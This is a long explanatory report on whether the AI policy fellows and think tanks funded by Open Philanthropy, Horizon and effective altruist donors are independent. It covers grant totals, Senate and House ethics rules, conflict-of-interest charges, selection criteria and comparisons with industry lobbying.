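# How Open Philanthropy, Horizon and effective altruists defend the independence of the AI experts they fund

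## Who pays for these experts, and what did critics object to in 2023?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with their money and time. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI, often because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, has been the one conspicuous funder of work on this concern in Washington. It funded a new think tank in 2019, and from 2022 it also paid for technology specialists to work inside Congress and federal agencies. On 13 October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology lobby for Politico, described these placements in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Most of the later argument about the experts' independence goes back to that article.

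Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), though more from GiveWell than from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, writes that for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

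Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to signal that it now advises other donors as well. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors had supplied a little over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money went to global health. The AI grants of 2023 can therefore be treated as very largely Tuna and Moskovitz's money.

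The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) is a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and pays their salaries while they work for a government office or a think tank. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said the idea came from CSET's trouble with hiring. People who knew the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and there were hardly any programmes where they could get it.

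Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the fellowship for a trial. It set aside $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort. Its page for that grant lists fifteen fellows, of whom ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits and five went into government, including two in the Senate. Horizon then became a separate organisation, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Its other supporters by late 2023 included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

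### How a fellowship works

A fellow here is someone who works full time for a host but is paid by an outside body. Candidates compete for places. In the round that Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* announced in 2022, they sent a CV, short answers about their motives and experience, an essay and, for think tank places, a writing sample. Outside advisers helped judge the applications. For Horizon's 2027 cohort, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Neither round required a policy background.

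Fellows then train for about ten weeks, part-time and mostly remotely, so that they can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. In early 2023 the training took seven to ten hours a week, with evening sessions and a closing weekend in Washington. It covered how government institutions work, who the main players are, and how to write for policymakers. Fellows bound for Congress that year instead had three weeks of full-time training, which Horizon ran with a partner institution. Fellows on every track now take the same course.

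The trainees then look for a host. Horizon introduces them to offices, comments on their application materials and helps them practise for interviews, but fellows choose where to apply and each office makes its own selection. Under the 2022 rules, a finalist who found no host within the matching period left the programme. This risk seems to have been small, since all fifteen finalists in the first round found a place and Horizon says its current matching rate is nearly 100 per cent.

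Placements last twelve months, or six for junior fellows, and can be renewed once, so most fellows can stay for at most two years. When Open Philanthropy still ran the scheme, it had to agree to any renewal, along with the fellow and the host. The host gets a full-time specialist and pays no salary. Horizon says it has more than a hundred current and former fellows, and that over 90 per cent of the alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, so the programme continues to affect Washington after the outside pay ends.

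In 2023 Horizon's standard salary was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, most of whom were recent graduates. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon wanted to pay enough that people wouldn't turn down the fellowship over salary, but not so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. In the 2027 cohort, fellows will receive $130,000 and junior fellows $78,000. A new grade of senior fellows, typically with twelve or more years of experience, will receive at least $190,000. Each fellow, at every grade, also gets $17,000 in place of benefits.

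### What permits the outside pay

Politico said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon cover salaries both on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. That may be true for federal agencies. For Congress it looks like a mistake, or at least a simplification, because the House and the Senate each have their own ethics rules for fellows paid by outside groups. Horizon was not the first to use those rules, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress.

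Under Senate Rule 41, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, an office may not use a person's full-time services for more than ninety days in a calendar year unless that person is on the Senate's staff, works for another part of the government, or agrees in writing to obey the Senate's code of conduct. Outside-paid fellows qualify through the written agreement, and the code then treats them as if the Senate employed them at the same pay. When someone paid with non-government money serves more than four weeks, the supervisor must tell the ethics committee who is paying and how much, at the start of the service, at the close of each quarter and at the end of the service.

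The rule calls for "the source of the compensation", which for a Horizon fellow would presumably be Horizon. It does not require fellows to name Horizon's own donors. Most fellows also would not have had to disclose their personal finances, because the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) set the salary threshold for that at $132,552, well above what Horizon paid in 2023.

The same committee accepts foundations as sponsors only if the programme is "primarily of educational benefit" to the fellow, rather than a way to get the office's official work done. The supervising senator decides whether a programme qualifies. This condition is in slight tension with the case for Horizon, which is that government lacks expertise and fellows supply it. Open Philanthropy's 2022 call listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among a congressional fellow's likely tasks. A fellow can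 presumably learn a good deal by drafting a bill, but the draft also serves the office.

The House Ethics Committee allows private organisations to sponsor fellows so long as this gives no "undue advantage to special interests". It tells offices not to assign fellows any duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In further guidance, the committee adds that the sponsor should have no affiliation with a congressional office and should be willing to state its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose or approve the fellows who work for them, but may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. It is hard to say what counts as a benefit. Few foundations would ever break the rule if it means money or business, but a good many might if it includes the passage of laws that the sponsor favours. Politico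 did not report that any office had broken the rules of either chamber.

### What Politico reported

Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom Politico called then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation. Another came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing regime for AI companies. Horizon had also placed fellows with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at the Senate's AI Insight Forum that September, a closed meeting of senators with technology executives and researchers.

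The list of committees and agencies mixes current and former fellows, and not all of them spent their time on AI regulation. Young's spokesperson said the fellow in that office dealt with biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Commerce Committee aide said its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. A dozen or so people is a small number for a takeover, but several of them worked in offices that were writing the Senate's AI proposals. The full cost also remained unknown. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy.

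Far more money went to the think tanks on which Congress and the agencies rely for analysis than to the fellowships, and CSET received the most. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre under Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments would eventually act on AI and would need good advice when they did. It listed as one risk of the grant that CSET might attract regulation too early and so do harm, which is nearly the opposite of what critics accused it of in 2023. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support, and its "alignment with" the centre's plans, if Matheny left.

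Politico reported another $42 million for CSET in 2021, a figure also given on CSET's website. The grant records for that year are somewhat higher. Open Philanthropy lists $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives $38.9 million over three years. Including the launch grant, the records total just under $102 million, compared with $97 million for Politico's two figures.

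Matheny did leave, first for the Biden White House and later to run RAND, a policy research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded. Politico reported that RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to research risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Its description of the April gift is slightly off. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny used that money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security; "potential risks from advanced AI" is the name of the portfolio the gift came from. Open Philanthropy later put the biosecurity gift at $14 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows a further $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Politico's article appeared, bringing the three gifts to $30 million.

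The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that works mainly on defence, received less, and Politico gave no amounts for it. The 2020 grant that the article mentioned, for the researcher Paul Scharre, was $116,744, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. In July 2022 the think tank received a larger grant of $5.1 million over three years for work on AI policy, according to the updated figure in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8.3 million for the same work.

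Politico published four more articles on the subject in December 2023. *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants...* covered fellows funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft. It was followed by *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key roles in Biden's AI order*, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* and *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*.

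### Three separate charges

The October article quoted several critics whose complaints are easy to confuse with one another, but a good answer to one may not address the others.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms.

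Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the funders could profit. He saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on AI law while their funders had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics also objected that the funders choose experts who hold one view of AI risk, or steer experts towards it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, spoke of "planting various people in various places" and feared that Congress would neglect the harm AI already does.

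## Is this funding different from industry lobbying?

Companies lobby with their own money, mostly to protect their business. Open Philanthropy's grants might deserve more trust because it publishes them, its donors do not expect to profit, and technology firms spend far more. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Levine and Moskovitz denied any profit motive, and the comparison of spending comes mainly from effective altruist writers.

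### Are the grants public?

Skaggs suspected that Horizon masked the fellows' real backers. In Politico, Skaggs asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only appeared to be independent of it.

The charge of concealment is hard to sustain for the first cohort. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists each fellow's host, including Senator Heinrich's office for Max Katz. Good Ventures, which paid for the grant, published the same list on its own site. Politico took some of its evidence from biographies and placements on Horizon's website, which Horizon would be unlikely to publish if it wanted to hide the fellows.

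Open Philanthropy's page also gives the office, which makes it more informative in that respect than the reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, examines a Microsoft report for the last quarter of 2024. The report shows that Microsoft paid $60,000 to the lobbying firm West Front Strategies, and it names three lobbyists. But it lists AI alongside cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so readers can't tell how much of the money went on AI. Nor can they tell which offices the lobbyists visited.

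A company has to file its lobbying report every quarter, while Open Philanthropy chooses what to put on its site and when. Levine withheld the later spending on fellows, saying the number was "in flux" and depended on how many placements ran for a second year. This explains why there was no final total, but not why Levine could not list the grants already made.

Judging by later tax filings, Zwetsloot's honest answer about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's budget would probably have been that it was very large. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on those filings, shows that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 for general support in 2023, about four times the budget of the first cohort and 99 per cent of the gifts Grantable records for that year. Cause IQ's similar profile, also titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, added the grant in August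 2024, ten months after Politico's article. It lists Horizon's 2023 expenses as $4.2 million, so the gift was presumably meant to last for several years.

The record for 2024 is much less clear. Good Ventures does not appear in it. Instead, Grantable lists $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust, $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from Daffy, which together supplied 97 per cent of the gifts recorded for that year. All three sponsor donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose sponsor appears in public filings as the giver, so the original donor may not be named. The donors could be Moskovitz and Tuna, people with no link to effective altruism, or employees of an AI company. The stated purpose of the largest gift, "health", does not help identify its donor.

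Another $6.5 million came in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages donor-advised funds. That money could include Open Philanthropy's launch funding, but the filing data don't show whether it does. If it also came from a donor-advised fund, nearly three-fifths of the $30.1 million recorded for 2022 to 2024 has no named donor. Rich people use these funds for ordinary tax reasons and for convenience, so using one doesn't prove that a donor wants to hide. But Skaggs asked for full disclosure, and the public doesn't have it for most of this money.

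Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), an entry in fundsforNGOs' donor directory. Such a policy would exclude donations from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not from someone whose fortune consists of shares in either company. Giving through a donor-advised fund would keep that person's name out of the filings.

### Do the funders stand to profit?

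*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* lists the many ties, as of October 2023, behind Stretton's charge of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy programme, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy was also funding Matheny's work at RAND,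 and he had just joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Levine called it "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were after money. Levine said that the $30 million for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said the investment in Anthropic had the same aim as the grants, to make advanced AI safer, and promised that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". RAND's spokesperson said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

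These replies are fairly convincing about personal greed. A grant pays no dividend, and a donor worth nearly $19 billion who has promised to give the returns away has little reason to bend AI law to increase them. But a director has duties to the company even without owning any of it, and Muehlhauser's other job was to recommend grants for work on AI policy. Moskovitz's pledge also reduces the conflict of interest without quite removing it. If a new law made Anthropic more valuable, he would be no richer, but the philanthropy would have more to spend, including on fellows.

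The critics worried about more than profit. Stretton thought that congressional fellows should not work on any issue where their funder "has specific policy interests at play", and Open Philanthropy has such interests in AI. Skaggs drew a comparison with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, which does not lobby for profit either.

Shareholdings and board seats change, so the list from 2023 may be out of date, but critics still make the general charge. Curi (2026) wrote in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Coefficient Giving had close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. The *Washington Examiner* published an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the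 companies to be fit to stop the technology. That is almost the reverse of the complaint in 2023, when critics thought effective altruists would regulate AI in ways that suited the leading firms.

### Who would gain from licensing?

The funders' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic matter financially only if a law would help one of those companies. The critics' main example was Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley's plan to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench "existing monopolies".

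Levine argued that rules on frontier models, the most capable systems, would give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage over companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In Levine's view, the rules would impose costs on those companies but not on start-ups and independent researchers, because they build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, saying that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give the advantage to today's leading companies.

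Both sides could be right, because they have different competitors in mind. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in testing, security and paperwork. A start-up that makes a small model for reading X-rays would pay nothing while OpenAI paid $10 million, as Levine says. But a start-up that wants to train a rival to OpenAI's best model would have to pay the same $10 million from a much smaller income and wait for the regulator's permission. This is Raji's case, and it seems more important here because OpenAI and Anthropic sell frontier models. Levine's argument also depends on the threshold staying high enough that small firms don't reach it as computing gets cheaper.

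The firms did not all act as if licensing would help them. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, which fits the critics' theory, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The split had changed by 2026. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group whose backers hold that regulation entrenches incumbents, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding rules for the leading developers. The Brockmans' gift would be odd if strict rules clearly favoured OpenAI. But the donations are weak evidence about licensing, because much of the fight in 2026 was over whether federal law should override state laws.

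People at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded did argue for licences. Matheny recommended them to the House Science Committee, and Scharre supported them too. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott wrote that about forty congressional staff of both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. There is much less evidence about the fellows. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the Horizon fellow in that office was working on the senator's licensing plan.

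### Is the money small beside what industry spends?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have compared its funding with industry lobbying. Zwetsloot came close, telling Politico that government offices needed their own experts so as not to be "overpowered by corporate lobbying", but did not compare the sums involved. Levine and Zwetsloot both likened Horizon to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither organization is fully separate from Horizon, since Cause IQ lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association.

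Writers in and around effective altruism compare the sums. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026), written for a programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, puts federal lobbying spending by eight large technology firms at $71 million in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* includes more companies and gives a total of more than $100 million, the first time it had passed that mark.

The budget for the first fifteen fellows was $2,869,940, or about $191,000 each, including training and other programme costs. To give a sense of scale, the table divides each company's 2025 lobbying spending, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, by that amount.

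| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Equivalent number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | 137 |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | 94 |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million | 68 |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | 49 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | 26 |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | about 15 |

Meta spent enough on lobbying to pay for the first cohort of fifteen fellows nine times over. OpenAI spent about as much on lobbying in 2025 as Open Philanthropy had set aside for that cohort. The fellowship funding was small compared with the lobbying budgets of the industry's largest companies, but fairly large compared with those of the companies that critics accused the fellowships of helping.

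Lobbying by those smaller companies has grown quickly since. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as before (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times). By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter, the three companies together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 per cent on the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) from POGO, the watchdog where Stretton worked. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology firm, though slightly below its quarterly average for 2025 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

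The available figures suggest that AI safety groups spend much less on lobbying than industry does. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* puts lobbying spending by that group, whose donors include Moskovitz, at $2.1 million, but gives no year. Open Philanthropy's political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, has hired the lobbying firm Kyle House Group. According to Legis1, the firm took in $570,000 from its twelve clients combined in a recent quarter, so the fund presumably paid it a modest amount.

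The $97 million that Politico counted in grants to the think tank CSET in 2019 and 2021 is more than three and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But those grants covered several years. The launch grant works out at $11 million a year and the August 2021 grant at about $13 million, so CSET had roughly $24 million a year from the two for the two years or so when they overlapped. That is slightly less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than Amazon spent.

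But comparing CSET's funding with Meta's lobbying counts research on only one side. CSET's researchers publish reports, while a company's lobbying total leaves out whatever it gives to think tanks, universities and its own fellowships. The lobbying totals are also too high for this comparison because they include issues other than AI. Meta lobbies on many such issues, and the filings don't show how much of its $26 million went on AI.

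Money spent on fellowships may also buy something different from money spent on lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that six technology companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Lobbyists write briefs, propose definitions and sometimes draft bills, but they work from outside the office and have to get a meeting first. A fellow works in the office all year and may be the only person there who knows the subject. Fifteen fellows are therefore probably more influential than $2.9 million of lobbying, though fellows answer to the office, while lobbyists answer to a client.

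### Election spending

The claim that safety advocates are heavily outspent is weakest for elections. In October 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". A week earlier, Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's races.

Most of the money on both sides goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if they do not coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the main group against strict regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other donors. By mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and Brockman had withdrawn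 a further gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Gage's count to 6 November is $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the groups that favoured regulation, including populist ones that have little to do with effective altruism.

Which side has the larger total depends on what is counted. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. Much of that money had not been spent, and the total includes Anthropic as part of the industry, while Gage puts Anthropic's $40 million on the side of safety. Either choice is defensible, since Anthropic is an AI company that pays to elect candidates who would regulate AI companies. None of this money paid for fellows, but it makes the debate harder to describe as one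 between philanthropy and industry.

### The Bull Moose Project's totals

By far the largest figures come from opponents of the safety movement. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It counts the fellowships as part of the machine. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* calls Bull Moose Project an "America First advocacy group". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post critical of the report, says the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

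The $5.9 billion total is a partisan count and is of little use for judging AI advisers. About two-thirds of it appears to be Coefficient Giving's grants, which the report puts at $3.9 billion. That is close to everything the organisation had given to any cause, including global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Another $611 million is political giving from donors who include Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried. The group calculates that 99.8 per cent of this went to Democrats, but many of the donations presumably had nothing to do with AI. In the group's press release, Bull Moose Project goes further and describes the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

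Nobody has spent the $37.8 billion yet. It seems to rest largely on promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the recipients are mostly unknown. If much of it went to organisations that train and place AI advisers, those organisations' budgets would depend on Anthropic's share price far more than Horizon's ever depended on Moskovitz's investment.

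## Who chooses the fellows and directs their work?

Open Philanthropy and Horizon also say that funders do not control the fellowship, in which case it should matter less who they are. Levine told Politico in October 2023 that Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in choosing the fellows, training them or finding them hosts. In the same article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Zwetsloot said that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

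A month later Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions and refused donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. In November 2025, replying to questions for the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon said that fellows' work "is entirely driven by their host organization".

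### The selection criteria since 2021

Levine was talking about the period when Open Philanthropy housed the fellowship. Zwetsloot was mostly describing Horizon as an independent body, but also told the Chronicle that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. Their statements are hardest to reconcile with the early documents.

Open Philanthropy announced the first round in 2021 on a web forum for effective altruists. The stated aim was to grow the community of people who work where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Apart from seniority, the announcement listed three selection criteria, the first being "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". The others were aptitude for policy work and some relevant expertise, which for a junior fellow might be a few classes or a term paper.

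Levine's statement could still be true, since Zwetsloot's team may have done all the screening. But if the team followed the announcement, it was screening for agreement with Open Philanthropy's priorities. Politico reported that spokespeople for both organisations denied screening for beliefs about long-term risk, but their denial is hard to accept for the first cohort. Someone can care about long-term risks and still think them improbable, so the announcement's criterion did not quite require belief in an AI catastrophe. However, a researcher who thought, like Raji, that Congress should deal first with biased and inaccurate systems would have had trouble meeting it.

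The wording was looser a year later. Open Philanthropy's 2022 programme page, for placements that began in 2023, asked for "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. The "or" meant that a machine-learning engineer with no opinion about catastrophe could apply. Politico also found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this language.

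The 2022 rules also required Open Philanthropy's consent for a second term, which gave it at least a potential role in placement. Levine described extensions as a choice for fellows and hosts, so Open Philanthropy may never have used its veto. Politico reported no case in which it did.

Horizon's text for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University posted for its students, does not mention long-term or catastrophic risk. It says competitive candidates generally have "demonstrated subject-matter expertise" from a job, research, coursework or "deep self-study". That is a change from 2021, though written criteria can't show how interviewers treat a candidate's opinions. Some of Horizon's recruits also still come from the movement. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the main effective altruism website, places the programme under AI safety, biosecurity and information security.

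Open Philanthropy published the calls for the 2022 and 2023 placements, so the fellows in Politico's article probably all applied under the older criteria. Horizon's current rules are better evidence about later fellows.

### Choosing advisers and directing them

A funder can influence advice by choosing who gives it, and a ban on directing the advisers would not prevent this. Suppose a foundation pays for ten advisers who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and never contacts them again. Each adviser gives an honest opinion, but ten offices hear much the same one. A funder with other priorities would have sent them different people.

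Bordelon made a similar argument when Schreckinger (2023) asked, in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, what the problem was if funders don't dictate recommendations. Bordelon replied that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its money beyond the area of work, but that so much money for one subject produced an "echo chamber" and made sceptics reluctant to go on the record. Another Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. One unnamed researcher is weak evidence that researchers generally fear losing funding, but they could have this fear even if no funder had ever threatened anyone.

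Horizon's donor policy covers only the direction of fellows' work. As Zwetsloot described it, Horizon turns away donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". That would exclude a donor who wanted fellows to work for a licensing bill, but not obviously one who wanted more people in government to take catastrophic risk seriously and had no particular bill in mind. Open Philanthropy announced a purpose close to the latter in 2021. The policy also depends on what donors reveal about their motives.

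Some of the replies address selection. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many grantees "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. The newspaper also found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation of it. These essays are the best evidence, because the fellows who wrote them had no need to please a reporter. They show that Horizon doesn't require one opinion, but not how common each opinion is among the hundred or so fellows and alumni. Neither Horizon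 nor its critics appear to have published a count.

The think tanks mainly denied that funders directed their work. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security said it took no institutional positions and accepted money only for purposes consistent with its mission. Such assurances do little to settle whether funders influence policy in other ways, as RAND's part in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI shows. Senator Ted Cruz's letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that made developers of powerful models report to the government.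 Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee the month before. The letter is partisan, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. All this can be true without any funder having broken RAND's guidelines. Alstott, whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, presumably recommended what he already believed, and Open Philanthropy had trusted Matheny personally, first at CSET and then at RAND.

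The Washington Examiner is hostile to this network, but its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes that Ben Buchanan's ties to CSET don't mean CSET's donors dictated his opinions. It adds that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan, a CSET researcher, joined the Biden White House and helped design its limits on chip exports to China. He said that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and Horizon defends its fellows in the same way.

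### Does the host's control answer Stretton?

Stretton said that congressional fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has a policy interest. He added that they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects from which their backers might gain, although Open Philanthropy had expected congressional fellows to do both.

The offices said their own members and staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator "is the decider" and the fellow always worked under senior aides. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked "under the direction of policy staff", and Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made "his own, independent decisions on policy". Horizon's current text likewise says that hosts fully supervise and direct the fellows' work.

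None of this meets Stretton's standard, which concerns the subject of the work, not who assigns it. If a senator tells a Horizon fellow to draft a bill on AI licensing, the senator is in complete control, but the fellow is still working on something that matters to the funder. Supervision is also weakest on the subjects where an office most needs a fellow's help. An office takes a specialist because its own staff don't know the subject, so they may not notice if the specialist leaves out an option or treats a disputed risk as settled.

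Hosts sometimes reach conclusions that the funders would dislike. In December 2023, two months after the House Science Committee spoke about its Horizon fellow, its chair and senior Democrat were among six members who wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency in charge of the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "fail to provide evidence of their claims", according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A footnote cited a RAND report on biosecurity as a worrying example. Whatever the fellow advised, the committee had not simply adopted Open Philanthropy's view.

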